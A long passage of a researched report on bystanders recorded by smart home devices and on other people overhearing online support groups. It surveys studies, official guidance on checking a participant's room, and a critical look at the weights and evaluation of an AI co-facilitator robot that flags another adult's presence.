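These cases show that the harms occur, but they are poor evidence of how often. Abu-Salma and colleagues chose not to count how many nannies held each view. None of the parents they interviewed mentioned firing a nanny over footage or knew of one who had left because of cameras. These parents did not employ the nannies in the study, so both sets of accounts can be true. The nanny interviews also date from late 2019.

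The Sydney researchers counted what happened in videos, which is closer to a measure of harm, but they did not measure what happened to the women afterwards. Surveys of bystanders mostly record what people worry about or would accept, though Despres and colleagues did ask about some actual events. Of their respondents, 19% had had a conflict about a smart device in their own home and 5% in someone else's. Roughly a third of those with conflicts at home, and about half of those with conflicts elsewhere, were not satisfied with how they ended. Conflicts are only a rough sign of harm, because a conflict could be about who controls the television, and a person too frightened to object would report none.

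The percentages from the three large surveys measure self-reported worry, acceptance and behaviour. None of the surveys compared people who had been recorded by a device with similar people who had not, or followed anyone over time to see whether they lost work, avoided treatment or became ill.

### Which recordings people object to

Frik and colleagues tested acceptance in the most detail. They assigned each of 761 American participants to imagine being either a device's owner or a bystander in one of four situations: a shared rental, a night at a friend's house, an Airbnb stay or domestic work. The device was a camera, a speaker or a door lock in a common area. Participants gave 33,674 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data in various formats, with various recipients and for various purposes.

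The table shows how much each change altered the odds of a more accepting rating, with the other features of the scenario held constant.

| Starting point | Changed to | Odds of a more accepting rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the device's owner | The owner's friends, family or neighbours | 82% lower |
| | Staff of an outside company | 77% lower |
| | Government, or the manufacturer's staff | 59% lower |
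| To keep people in the home safe | To monitor work | 82% lower |
| | To recommend products or services | 79% lower |
| | To share a memory | 75% lower |
| | To enforce house rules | 68% lower |
| | To fix or improve the device | 50% lower |
| | To help investigate a crime | 77% higher |
| From a camera | From a smart speaker | 43% lower |
| | From a smart door lock | 75% higher |
| As an audio recording | As a log of when someone used the device | 19% higher |

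Passing data to the owner's contacts and using it to monitor work reduced acceptance most, and both resemble what happened in the documented cases. The door-lock result was no longer statistically significant in the more detailed models.

Participants rated speakers worse than cameras, although they did not rate audio recordings significantly differently from video. People's views of a device therefore depend on more than what it captures. Windl and Mayer found a clearer example in a survey of 170 people, who considered phones and other personal computers less of a privacy concern than smart home devices with the same capabilities. A partner may worry less about a laptop that transcribes speech in the bedroom than about a smart speaker there, even if the laptop records more of what he says.

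In Frik and colleagues' study, the type of relationship made no significant difference to acceptance on its own. But in a model that let its effect vary with the recipient, the odds of acceptance were 166% higher for domestic work than for shared housing. The researchers suggest that employers' power may partly explain this. People who imagine doing the job may expect to be monitored, and some nannies also considered cameras normal even though they disliked being on camera.

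Owners' relationships with bystanders mattered more when a bystander asked them to change something. Alshehri and colleagues surveyed 200 owners and 100 bystanders through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found that 70% of owners were willing to address a family member's privacy concerns, but only 51% would do so for a domestic worker. Many owners cited safety. One said they would wonder why an uncomfortable worker did not want to be monitored, and would find another worker if there was no good reason.

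In Frik and colleagues' main analysis, participants playing owners and those playing bystanders did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found a flow of data. The two groups did differ on more general questions. Of those playing owners, 44% thought it acceptable for owners to share bystanders' data, compared with 25% of those playing bystanders. Those playing owners were also twice as likely to say that bystanders needed no privacy controls (12% compared with 6%).

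Alshehri and colleagues found that owners and bystanders also differed over what they wanted to negotiate. Nine in ten owners were more willing to discuss the sharing of data than its collection or storage. Almost all bystanders wanted to discuss collection as well.

### Why people named more concerns about their own homes

In the four-country survey, Despres and colleagues asked the same people about devices in their own homes and in other people's. Respondents named concerns more often about devices in their own homes, which seems at first to undermine the case for bystanders.

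| | Own home | Other people's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one concern | 51% | 33% |
| At least somewhat comfortable with devices | 80% | 73% |
| Knew some or all of a device's privacy settings | 63% | 10% |
| Took no precautions around a device | 53% | 66% |
| Wanted no further privacy options | 11% | 13% |

People were also slightly more comfortable at home, so naming a concern is not the same as feeling uneasy. Respondents in Mexico were the most likely both to have concerns and to be comfortable. Someone who uses a speaker every day has more chances to think about what it records than an occasional guest, and may also be more used to it. The researchers always asked about people's own homes first, so some respondents may have written less the second time.

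Video was respondents' third most common concern in other people's homes, where they worried especially about cameras they did not know about. It was not a common concern in their own homes. Some said their own cameras pointed outdoors, or that they knew who could see the footage.

People at home had not always set up the devices around them. When asked about a particular device, 22% said that someone else in the household had set it up. The survey would count a partner who never agreed to a transcription tool in his bedroom as a person at home, the group that named concerns more often. Consistent with this, Cobb and colleagues found in a representative survey of 386 American adults that people who owned no smart devices were often uncomfortable imagining them in their own homes, but less concerned about them in homes they entered for work. Short visits may be easier to tolerate than living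 with a device, which would also fit the nannies' unease about cameras they faced all day.

### Whether bystanders who do not object are indifferent

In Despres and colleagues' four-country survey, two thirds of respondents named no concerns about other people's devices. In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, 72 of 100 bystanders said they felt uncomfortable or vulnerable about devices in other people's homes collecting their data. The results probably differ partly because Despres and colleagues asked about concerns before mentioning privacy, while Alshehri and colleagues asked in a survey about data practices. The samples also differed. Nearly everyone in the four-country survey had smart devices at home, whereas Alshehri and colleagues' bystanders had none, and 18 of them had never been in a smart home.

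Some bystanders do not mind being recorded. The nannies who were comfortable with their employers' speakers and televisions knew about the devices, often used them and thought they posed little risk. In Frik and colleagues' survey, people imagining themselves as bystanders accepted many uses of their data for safety or criminal investigations after reading exactly who would receive it.

Some apparent indifference looks more like resignation. Alshehri and colleagues classified 27 of their 100 bystanders as indifferent and asked why. Of these, 40% thought they had no privacy rights in someone else's home, 32% felt helpless because everything collects data, and only 28%, or about eight people, accepted the exchange of data for useful features.

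Bystanders' silence is weak evidence that they don't mind being recorded. Some parents assumed that nannies who asked nothing about cameras did not care, but some nannies kept quiet because they feared that asking would make them look suspicious. One family installed a second camera without telling the nanny, reasoning that she had been fine with the first. Many owners in Alshehri and colleagues' survey likewise saw no need to explain their devices because visitors never asked. Most bystanders did not expect an explanation, usually because they doubted that the owners understood the devices. Indeed, 70% of owners said they understood their devices' data practices only partly or not at all.

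People who have not noticed a recording are the hardest to tell apart from people who do not mind it. Alice would have reported no concern as she left the shopping centre. The four-country survey asked respondents about a device in someone else's home. 90% did not report knowing any of its privacy settings, yet only 13% said they wanted no privacy options for it. Many people who took no action evidently had preferences when asked.

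Frik and colleagues' study varied whether the owner had told the bystander about the device and found no significant effect on acceptance. This result can't separate indifference from not noticing, because participants in the "did not tell" condition had just read that the device was there and was collecting information about them. They could judge an owner's secrecy but could not experience being unaware. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people leaving a real home what had recorded them, tell them what actually had, and then ask again how they felt, which none of the three surveys did.

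## How facilitators handle another person in a participant's room

The facilitator of an online group gets a small picture and sound from each participant's home. If a woman's partner walks into her bedroom off camera, the facilitator will find out only if he speaks while her microphone is on, she visibly reacts, or another member notices something. Most of the evidence on such moments comes from services that moved online in 2020 and 2021, when lockdowns kept whole households at home all day. Staff at these services had to notice other people without help from AI.

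### What cameras and muted microphones hide

A laptop camera shows a face and part of the wall behind it, so a facilitator cannot see someone standing beside the laptop. Participants have the same limited view of the facilitator. Leung, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Technology Affordance in an Information and Communication Technology Delivered Group Psychotherapy*, studied online groups for older people in Hong Kong. When a therapist demonstrating an exercise was partly out of frame, some participants tilted their heads to see past the edge of the picture, as if she were in the room with them.

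Some groups meet without video because members are shy or have slow connections. A facilitator quoted in *Group Cohesion and Necessary Adaptations in Online Hearing Voices Peer Support Groups* said of members that on Zoom "it's just so much easier to hide". This applies equally to anyone sitting next to them.

Muting also makes it harder for facilitators to notice another person in the room. In the Hong Kong groups, Zoom let only one voice through when several people spoke at once, so the therapists muted everyone and called on them in turn. A muted laptop still plays the group's voices into the bedroom, so the partner could listen for half an hour without the facilitator hearing him. The facilitator could hear him, and the AI tool could transcribe him, only when the woman unmuted herself to speak.

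Facilitators rely on indirect signs that someone else is in the room. When participants in Hong Kong unmuted, the others sometimes heard a television or a family conversation. Some relatives broke in to correct or explain what a participant had just said. One participant, whose son was at home, recalled whispering: "I kept my voice down so that he wouldn't hear me." A sudden whisper may be the only sign a facilitator gets, but the participant could just as well be whispering because they are upset.

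### Who was listening in four countries

The most serious cases come from groups for mothers and young children affected by family violence. *Once upon a Pandemic* (Bunston, Haufe and colleagues, 2022) describes four online groups that two Australian services ran during lockdowns, with about seven mothers in all. The mothers had agreed beforehand to protect one another's confidentiality, not to record sessions and to be clear about who would be present. But three times, in different groups, the facilitators became aware of someone the mother had not mentioned.

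In one incident, a mother took several phone calls from a partner whom a court had ordered not to contact her or her child. The facilitators did not know at first who was calling. In the other two, someone else was in the house, in one case the violent partner. The facilitators followed up all three incidents outside group time.

The facilitators dealt openly with at least one uninvited listener. During an early session, a mother's stepfather sat just off camera (he may have been the other person in the house in the third incident). A male facilitator told the group that the stepfather was there and used his presence to start a discussion of fathers and men's violence. Bunston and colleagues thought this had kept the group from splintering.

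Their paper is a case study by people involved in the work, and it can include only the listeners they found out about. It can't show how often someone listens in, but it shows that a violent partner can be in the house during a group even after the mother has agreed to say who will be present.

For *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementing a Community-Based Psychosocial Support Intervention* (2024), Chaparro Buitrago, Rattner and colleagues interviewed 25 members of support groups in Quibdó, a Colombian city badly affected by armed conflict, and held a discussion with nine staff. Ten of the members had attended by video, and one of them sometimes joined from work. This participant's boss liked the talks, asked if she could join and at times listened in. The boss seems to have meant no harm, but an employee can't easily send a boss away, and the other members had no say.

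Staff of the Colombian programme went through a safety checklist with remote participants and told them to join from a private place. But staff also let participants turn their cameras off, for comfort and to save bandwidth, and then could not check whether they were alone. When interviewed, neither participants nor staff mentioned the checklist as useful. Some members held back because, as one staff member put it, "you never knew who was listening", so the possibility of a listener can harm a group even when nobody is there.

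*An Exploration of Practitioners’ Experiences of Delivering Digital Social Care Interventions* (Hickey, Dunne and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 102 staff and 19 focus groups with 106 staff at the children's charity Barnardos in the Republic of Ireland. Staff described seeing household members and other third parties on screen, walking around or sitting in the room during group programmes, and worried that the other participants might not realise they could be overheard. In the survey, 69% named inadequate home environments as a barrier for families, but that answer covered a lack of childcare as well as a lack of privacy, so it is not a count of intrusions.

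Leung and colleagues held focus groups in Hong Kong with 22 people, aged 73 on average, who had been in programmes for older people with symptoms of depression. They also observed sessions and read therapists' notes. Participants tended to join sessions from living spaces they shared with family, in a city where the median home is 40 square metres. Having relatives present made some less willing to talk, especially about the family. But one participant found it easier to open up at home than in a community centre, if nobody else was in.

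None of these studies measured how often someone overhears an online group. *Exploring access to health and social supports*, a review of support for survivors of partner violence, cites more than twenty studies in which survivors had less privacy when seeking help, partly because abusers or relatives were at home. Most of that research dates from the pandemic. With more people back at work, a partner may be out during a daytime session, though probably not during an evening one.

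### A protocol for checking the room

*Conducting Virtual, Synchronous Focus Groups Among Black Sexual Minority Men* (Dangerfield, Wylie and Anderson, 2021) describes one of the stricter procedures for keeping third parties out. The US researchers ran eight Zoom groups on HIV prevention with 39 men between March and June 2020, limiting each group to five participants. The stakes were high because a listener in the room could have learned that a participant had sex with men.

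1. Before the session, each man received an email telling him to find a private place and use headphones. The team warned him that he might have to show his surroundings on camera, and that they would remove him if another person entered his space.
2. He joined through a password-protected link, which he had agreed to keep to himself.
3. Once everyone was there, the facilitator asked each man to confirm aloud that he was in a private place.
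4. The men and the facilitators then showed their rooms on camera. The team skipped this step for a man who was alone in his car, had headphones on, or had already been seen walking around with his phone and nobody behind him.
5. The facilitator asked whether the men felt safe enough to share their views, then locked the meeting so that nobody else could join.
6. The men changed their screen names to pseudonyms before the discussion began.

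The exception for headphones is a weak point. Headphones keep other people from hearing the group, but they do not show that the wearer is alone, and anyone beside him can still hear what he says.

The team removed one man because of technical problems combined with what they call a "suspicious location". Other participants had alerted the facilitators through private chat messages. Two men joined from their cars. Of the 30 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 29 agreed that the other participants had been in a private space, and one was neutral.

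These results show that men in such groups will accept the checks and feel reassured by them. But the survey measured what participants believed, and there were no groups without the checks for comparison, so we can't conclude that the rooms were empty. The survey also missed people whom the rules kept away. During recruitment, research assistants noticed that younger men lacked private places to join from.

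Many therapists would switch off the private chat that exposed the suspicious location. *Online Group Psychotherapy* (Andrews, Ross and Maroney, 2024) reviewed 33 papers on running online therapy groups and found advice to limit or disable the chat, because it distracts members and can become a hidden channel between them. A compromise would be to let members message only the facilitator.

### What official guidance asks for

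*Group teletherapy*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), advises therapists who run groups by video, including groups for substance use disorder, to set clear ground rules. Common examples include keeping the camera on and attending from a room where the participant can be alone, but HHS requires neither. The guidance also recommends using only first names in introductions and having consent forms that explain the limits to confidentiality. It has no procedure for when somebody walks into a participant's room.

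The *Ethics and Confidentiality Tip Sheet* (2020) from the ATTC Network, a training network for addiction treatment, tells facilitators to move a member to the video platform's waiting room if a non-member enters the member's room, and to readmit the member a few minutes later. The member cannot hear the group or be heard by it while waiting. Facilitators may remove a member who breaks the group's agreements, for example by having other people in the room, but if confidentiality is not at risk, they should first give the member a chance to change their behaviour.

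Other bodies focus on warning participants. In *Considerations for Group Speech-Language Pathology Treatment in Telepractice*, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association says that people in a participant's room may overhear private information about others in the group. It wants consent forms to cover this accidental disclosure, especially in residential care, where patients may share rooms and remote staff cannot control who is nearby. This is more candid than promising privacy, but a warning does not prevent the disclosure.

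A group can also admit the other person. *Telehealth Interventions Delivering Home-based Support Group Videoconferencing*, a review of support groups that met by video from home, mentions a study that allowed a guest in the room if this was agreed beforehand and the guest stayed visible. In another study, relatives of people with brain injuries joined occasionally, and the group accepted them. This works when the visitor is a fellow carer, but it would work poorly in a substance-use group if the visitor were the person a member wanted to talk about.

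### What each measure protects, and what it costs

The partner can hear the group and the AI tool can transcribe him, and headphones or muting deals with only one of these exposures.

| Measure | Does it stop the partner hearing the group? | Does it keep his words out of the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| The woman wears headphones | Yes | No |
| She mutes her microphone | No | Yes, until she unmutes |
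| She turns her camera off | No | No |
| She shows the room at the start | Only if he is there then and leaves | Only if he is there then and leaves |
| She joins from a room where she is alone | Yes, unless sound carries through the walls | Yes, unless sound carries through the walls |
| The facilitator moves her to the waiting room | Yes, while she is there | Yes, while she is there |

Headphones offer the most protection for the least trouble. When a woman joins from a bedroom with her partner present, they keep him from hearing the other members, who cannot see him and have no control over what happens there. They protect the woman less, because he can still hear what she says. Cleveland State University's *Best Practices When Participating in Virtual Groups* therefore advises members to choose a place where they will be safe even if overheard, such as a parked car. Headphones are cheap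 enough for a programme to post to everyone, which would help people like those in Hong Kong who had none or could not use them.

A private room is much harder to provide. In Quibdó, about a quarter of people live in homes that are overcrowded or structurally inadequate. For *Sociotechnical Challenges in Implementing Domestic Violence Screening via Telehealth and In-Person Care*, Freed, Sharko and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians in New York City. A social worker among them said of a patient who shared a one-bedroom apartment with five other people, "that person's working with what they got". Some therapists in Andrews and colleagues' review also ask that the space not be a living room or bedroom, which leaves only the kitchen or bathroom in a small flat.

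A strict rule requiring a private room excludes people with the least space, who may also have the fewest other sources of help. Joining from a car works only for people who have one. One therapist in Hong Kong had the better idea of letting participants join the video session from a community centre. A programme that insists on privacy could reasonably be expected to provide a private place, but a room across town is little use to a woman who cannot leave the house without explaining where she is going.

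Asking a participant to show her room on camera to check that it is private also reduces her privacy, because she has to show her bedroom to the whole group, along with any partner or child who is there. If an AI tool is recording video, it records them too. Bunston and colleagues' facilitators sometimes felt intrusive, partly because they had discovered people in the home whom the mothers had not mentioned. They also saw much of the mothers' homes, since the mothers followed their children around with a phone or tablet. Some of the homes were cramped or dilapidated, and the facilitators were uncomfortably aware that their own were not.

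The review of home video groups found no study that reported seeing into one another's homes as a problem. In *Refugee Women's Receptiveness for Virtual Engagement on Reproductive Health*, however, one woman suggested that everyone turn their cameras on at the start to prove that no men were in their rooms. Others in the study wanted to keep their cameras off and use nicknames, for privacy from the group itself.

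A scan also misses anyone who enters after it ends. It would not have shown the woman's partner, who came into her bedroom halfway through the session. A facilitator who still wants a scan could ask for it one to one before admitting each participant, so that participants at least don't have to show their rooms to the whole group.

### When a spoken check is dangerous

Facilitators can ask each participant whether they are alone, which takes seconds and exposes nothing on camera. But the answer is least reliable when it matters most. A physician interviewed by Freed and colleagues imagined an abuser listening out of view and said of the person being asked, "what else are they going to say aside from yes?"

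Participants who wrongly say they are in a private space may also have harmless reasons. *Opportunities for technologically driven dialogical health communication*, a study of health workers in rural South Africa, describes an interviewee who confirmed that he was in a private space. Voices in the background soon showed that he was not, and he told the interviewer that he would manage. He may have meant only that the place was private enough for him. In a group, he would also have been deciding whether it was private enough for the other members.

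Asking a participant whether she is safe can do harm as well as fail. She may have told her partner that she is on a work call or in a cookery class. If he hears the facilitator ask, he learns what sort of call it is and that she may have talked about him. *Perspectives on delivering safe and equitable trauma-focused intimate partner violence interventions* reports interviews with 24 service providers in Alberta, Canada. One described a client who had finally opened up about her situation but could hardly speak on the phone, because she did not know where her partner was and feared he would overhear even a word. An automated alert that announced a second person aloud would create the same danger.

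Boston Medical Center's *Domestic Violence Tele Health Resources* (2020) tells staff to assume that patients are not alone, even if they say they are. Staff should open by asking how the patient and family are coping, which is safe for others to overhear, rather than asking about safety or abuse. A psychiatry article published by MDedge recommends asking "Who is in the room with you?" and dropping the subject of abuse if the answer includes an adult or a child over two. Facilitators can follow both recommendations by believing a participant who says someone is there but not relying on one who says nobody is.

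If the clinician knows another person is in the room, the clinician can ask them to leave so that the patient does not have to. The California Telehealth Resource Center, summarising advice from a medical journal, suggests telling the person that health-privacy law requires the patient to be alone. Many support groups could not honestly say this, because that law does not cover them, but they could cite a group rule that applies to everyone.

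Services that work with abuse survivors prefer signals agreed in advance. In *Staff perspectives on the impact of COVID 19*, almost all the staff interviewed at British domestic abuse services said they set up a code word with every client, including those who said they had left the relationship. Providers in Alberta described a safe word that ends the session, after which they contact the client by another agreed method. One therapist and client had a sign that the client could show on screen if she needed immediate help. Another provider pretended to be a telemarketer when phoning clients and listened for a coded reply.

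These methods let a participant raise the alarm without the listener knowing, as long as the facilitator has arranged them with her alone, because a code word announced to a whole group soon stops being secret. The evidence for them comes from the accounts of experienced staff, and neither study tested whether the signals prevented violence. They also don't help someone who hasn't told the facilitator that there is anything to fear, which is why the British staff gave a signal to everyone.

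### Why follow-up came after the session

In the Australian groups, the facilitators contacted the mothers privately afterwards. Bunston and colleagues' account suggests several good reasons for doing this, though they do not state it as a rule.

The facilitators often could not tell what was happening in a participant's room. When a phone rang, they did not know who was calling, and they learned only in a private conversation that it was the man the court had barred. Asking the mother during the session would have made her reveal this to the other mothers, and perhaps to someone in her own house. If the violent partner was at home, he might have heard both the question and her answer.

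A private conversation also gave the facilitators time to find out what the contact meant for the mother and her child. Mothers who stay in touch with a violent partner may be afraid of him, attached to him or both, and the right help depends on which. The facilitators could offer support themselves or go through other workers in their agency who already knew the family. They had told the mothers at the start that they would raise concerns with them directly and would contact child protection if a child was at risk. Bunston and colleagues describe a conflict between respecting a family's privacy at home and protecting the children who live there.

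When a group meets in person, a facilitator can speak privately with someone as they leave. *Video Conferencing Peer Support and Rarer Forms of Dementia*, a study of online groups for carers, lists the loss of such private moments among the ethical problems of meeting by video. Its facilitators also used follow-ups. A breakout room, a separate video room for part of a group, is only a partial substitute, because it takes the other members out of earshot but does not remove a partner who is in the participant's room.

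If the facilitator waits until tomorrow to say anything, the man in the house can keep listening to the other members today. The stepfather's case shows that speaking up at once can work, but those facilitators evidently felt able to name the listener. When facilitators do not know who is there, they can still protect the group without questioning anyone. They could remind everybody to put on headphones, move the conversation to something harmless, or send the member to the waiting room as if the connection had failed.

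Moving the woman in the bedroom to the waiting room is probably the best first step. It keeps her partner from hearing the group and the tool from transcribing him, and the facilitator does not have to decide on the spot whether he is dangerous. The facilitator should not mention a man's voice when moving her, since neither of them can be sure how he would react.

A follow-up message can also put a survivor at risk if her partner sees it. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organisation, warns in *Online Support Groups for Survivors* that someone with access to a survivor's devices or accounts may read her emails and texts. A controlling partner would learn a great deal from a message saying "We noticed someone was with you tonight". In its advice on video calls, NNEDV recommends agreeing beforehand what happens if a survivor has to hang up suddenly, including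 who will call back and how long they will wait. The American Medical Association's *Tips to help you ID intimate partner violence via telehealth* suggests using yes-or-no questions to ask a patient how to check back safely. If the facilitator agrees a follow-up plan with every member before the first session, nobody has to explain in front of a partner why she needs one.

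## How an AI co-facilitator flags another adult in the room

The facilitator of an online group can move a member to the waiting room only after someone notices that another person is with the member. *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that might help. It sits beside the facilitator's laptop, analyses the group's conversation and suggests when to step in. One of the signs it checks for is a "Privacy Issue", which the researchers define as the presence of another adult in a participant's space.

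The groups were much like the one in the bedroom example. People in the rural United States met on Zoom for three 90-minute sessions over three weeks. They set goals for their relationships, then for their health, and finally for the following three to six months. They could also ask for HIV and hepatitis C tests and for Narcan, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Fighting the Opioid Epidemic* describes what appears to be the same programme, which ran from February to December 2024 and included both people who use substances and other community members. Because the groups were mixed, someone who overheard a participant could not be sure that the speaker used drugs, but might find out within minutes.

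### From the facilitator's laptop to a suggestion

Suppose the woman's partner walks in while her microphone is on and makes his remark about the beer in the fridge. The system would process his sentence as follows.

1. His voice comes out of the facilitator's laptop along with everyone else's. The robot's microphone picks it up and streams it to a server.
2. On the server, the speech-recognition model Whisper turns the sound into text with time stamps.
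3. GPT-4, a large language model, goes through the transcript one minute at a time and fills in a fixed list of concepts. Some are yes-or-no questions and others are counts or ratings. They cover emotions such as "Sad" and "Admiration", behaviour such as "Passive", talk about goals, and "Privacy Issue".
4. GPT-4 also adds the new minute to a running summary of the session.
5. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical formula, multiplies each concept's score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It converts the total into a probability that the facilitator should intervene, and then into a yes or no.
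6. If the answer is yes, GPT-4 writes a short recommendation and a reason for it, based on the summary, the session's goals, the latest transcript and some examples of what experts did. The robot displays the recommendation and speaks it aloud, though the facilitator can choose text only.

The list of scores and the formula make up a concept bottleneck model, which scores concepts people can understand and then predicts from those scores alone. A facilitator who wonders why the robot spoke up can check the scores and find, for example, that GPT-4 had marked a privacy issue. With a model that goes straight from transcript to answer, the facilitator would have to guess. The advice is less transparent because GPT-4 writes it from the full transcript.

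The system works in one-minute steps, so the partner may hear up to a minute of the group before any warning arrives. Spoken suggestions are also risky because, if the facilitator's microphone is on, the whole group and the other adult could hear the robot's warning. Facilitators of groups like this one should probably use text suggestions only.

### Eight recordings and 517 one-minute segments

Zhao and colleagues developed and tested the system on recordings of eight sessions and report no trial in a live group. Social scientists marked each moment in the recordings when the facilitator needed to step in, and gave a reason. Common reasons were that a participant was talking too much or not paying attention, or that it was time for people to make plans.

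The researchers used the minute before each mark as an example of when to intervene, which gave 358 segments. For examples of when not to, they cut stretches of at least five minutes without a mark into one-minute pieces. This gave another 159 segments, for a total of 517.

The experts averaged about 45 marks per session, or one every two minutes if the sessions ran their full length. A system that agreed with them would interrupt the facilitator dozens of times a session, and a warning about another adult would be just one of those messages. The test also left out quiet minutes from the shorter gaps between marks. Those minutes are probably harder to classify than minutes from a long calm stretch. The eight recordings are also a small sample if this is the programme the Annenberg School describes, whose supervisor attended more than 100 sessions.

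### What a coefficient of 0.644 does

"Privacy Issue" had the largest positive weight in the formula (0.644), followed by "Missed Session Question" (0.554), "Sad" (0.463) and a rating of how much people discussed barriers to their goals (0.446).

These weights act on odds, the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. Raising a concept's score by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the concept's weight. For "Privacy Issue" this is *e*^0.644, or about 1.904. Zhao and colleagues print an odds ratio of 1.984, but their other three odds ratios match their weights, so 1.984 is probably a misprint for 1.904.

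Multiplying the odds by 1.90 raises the probability by a smaller factor. If the formula without the privacy flag gives a 20% probability that the facilitator should intervene, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The flag raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.904 = 0.476, which is a probability of 0.476 / 1.476, or about 32%.

| Probability without the flag | Odds without the flag | Odds with the flag | Probability with the flag | Probability using the printed 1.984 |
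|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.476 | 32% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.904 | 66% | 66% |

The starting probability affects the result much more than the misprint, which changes almost nothing. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the robot would stay silent in the first case even though GPT-4 had correctly detected another adult. The flag pushes the probability past the cut-off only if it is already above about 34%. A partner who walks in during a calm minute might therefore cause no alert.

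Other concepts can also cancel the flag. "Admiration" has a weight of -0.524, because the experts rarely wanted to interrupt a group that was going well. If GPT-4 marks both concepts in the same minute, and each counts as one unit, the weights sum to 0.120 and the odds rise by only 13%. Members may well express admiration just after someone has confided something difficult, which is a bad time for a stranger to be listening.

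"Afraid" also has a negative weight. Zhao and colleagues explain that fear alone is not enough to call for an intervention, but the negative weight goes further and makes one less likely. If the woman sounds afraid because her partner has come in, her fear counts against an alert. The formula only adds up separate concepts, so it cannot treat fear and another adult together as more serious than either alone. It would be safer to alert the facilitator whenever GPT-4 marks a privacy issue, whatever the other scores. The concept bottleneck at least makes this flaw easy to find, because anyone can read the weights.

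"Privacy Issue" has the largest weight but may not be the most influential concept. It is a yes-or-no concept, so it can rise by only one unit, while some of the ratings go up to 5. If the researchers used the raw ratings in the formula, a two-point rise in the rating for discussion of barriers would count for more than the presence of another adult in the room. They do not report whether they rescaled the ratings, how many segments contained a privacy issue, or how uncertain the coefficient is. With eight sessions, the coefficient could be based on a handful of visitors.

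The coefficient also doesn't show why the experts wanted an intervention. When a partner walks in, the woman may turn away from the screen, and an expert may mark the moment because she has stopped paying attention. "Privacy Issue" would then get a high weight even if none of the experts were thinking about privacy.

### What a transcript leaves out

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies entirely on transcribed text and hope to add video and tone of voice. For now, whether it can detect the partner depends on who speaks and whether the microphone is on.

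| In the bedroom | In the transcript | Can the software detect him? |
|---|---|---|
| He listens without speaking | Nothing | No |
| He speaks while her microphone is off | Nothing | No |
| He speaks while her microphone is on | His words, with no name attached | Only if the words give him away |
| She tells the group that he has come in | Her words | Yes, but the facilitator has heard her too |

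The system as described has no step that separates voices, so GPT-4 could easily attribute the remark about beer to the woman. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can detect a man from a transcript if he doesn't speak. The robot is most useful when the partner says something revealing that the facilitator misses, perhaps because several people are talking or the facilitator is thinking about what to ask next.

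The coefficient doesn't show how often GPT-4 gets "Privacy Issue" right. To measure that, people would have to watch the videos, note when another adult was present and compare their notes with GPT-4's scores. Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison, and even that would miss anyone who stayed silent and out of view.

Leung, Wouterloot and colleagues (2024) made this kind of check for group cohesion in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator (AICF) for Detecting and Monitoring Group Cohesion Outcomes*. Their software looks for signs of cohesion, such as gratitude and mutual support, in Canadian cancer support groups that meet by typed chat. Human scorers reviewed 6,797 messages and found that the software had detected only 52% of the cohesive ones. After the team improved it with the scorers' feedback, it detected 70% in a new set of messages. It often missed idioms and supportive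 remarks without obvious words such as "we" or "us". A visitor's remark may also lack obvious words, so GPT-4's scores for "Privacy Issue" need the same check.

### What a recall of 0.991 leaves open

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the model's recall of 0.991, meaning that it missed about 3 of the 358 segments that needed an intervention. They argue that a support tool needs high recall because a missed alert leaves the facilitator without help.

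High recall is easy to achieve if false alarms do not matter. A rule that flagged every segment would have a recall of 1.0. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were right, would be 69%, because 358 of the 517 segments called for an intervention. A useful model has to do better, but it could have a precision well above 69% and still raise many false alarms. For example, a model with a recall of 0.991 and a false positive rate of 50%, meaning that it wrongly flagged half of the 159 quiet segments, would have a precision of about 82%.

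When the researchers gave GPT-4 the raw transcripts and asked it directly whether to intervene, it did much worse than their model on every measure, and adding examples from the experts barely helped. This supports scoring concepts first, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers fitted their formula to hundreds of labelled segments and gave GPT-4 a few examples at most.

None of these figures is specific to privacy. If another adult was present in only three of the 358 segments, the model could have missed all three and still had a recall of 0.991. It could also have flagged them for another reason, such as sadness in the same minute.

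The researchers tested the model with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the segments into five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The model did nearly as well on a separate held-out set. But the researchers do not state whether they kept all the segments of a session together when they divided the data. If they shuffled the segments first, nearly every session would have had minutes in both the training and the test data.

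Minutes from one session have the same participants, the same facilitator and often the same subject, and may even have the same partner in the same bedroom. A model can do well on such a test by picking up what is typical of those eight sessions, and then do worse in a ninth. Because the formula receives only a short list of scores, it cannot memorise names or phrases, so the concept bottleneck reduces this risk but does not remove it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge transfers to new sessions, and say in their abstract that it also generalises across groups and improves the performance of novice facilitators. However, they report no breakdown by group and no test with novices.

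Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, avoided the problem when they developed an AI facilitator for typed group chats. Each of their 144 three-person teams held three conversations, and they kept all of a team's conversations in the same part of the data, so the test set contained only teams that were not in the training data. They then tried the facilitator live with 154 new teams. Zhao and colleagues could do something similar with their eight sessions by training on seven and testing on the one left out, repeating this until each session has been tested once.

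### How a facilitator can correct a score

A facilitator who sees that GPT-4 has scored a concept wrongly can change the score, and the formula recalculates its recommendation. Zhao and colleagues give two examples. In one, a participant felt stuck but was motivated to change, and GPT-4 gave the participant 5 for "Deny Changes". The formula recommended an intervention until the researchers changed the score to 0. In the other, people gave short answers while introducing themselves, and GPT-4 gave them 5 for "Passive". The formula did not recommend an intervention. With the score at 0, it recommended one, which matched the experts' view that introductions are a good time to encourage people to say more.

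The researchers simulated these corrections by picking cases they knew the formula had got wrong, finding the faulty score and replacing it with the right one. A facilitator would have to do the same while leading a group, with a new set of scores arriving every minute.

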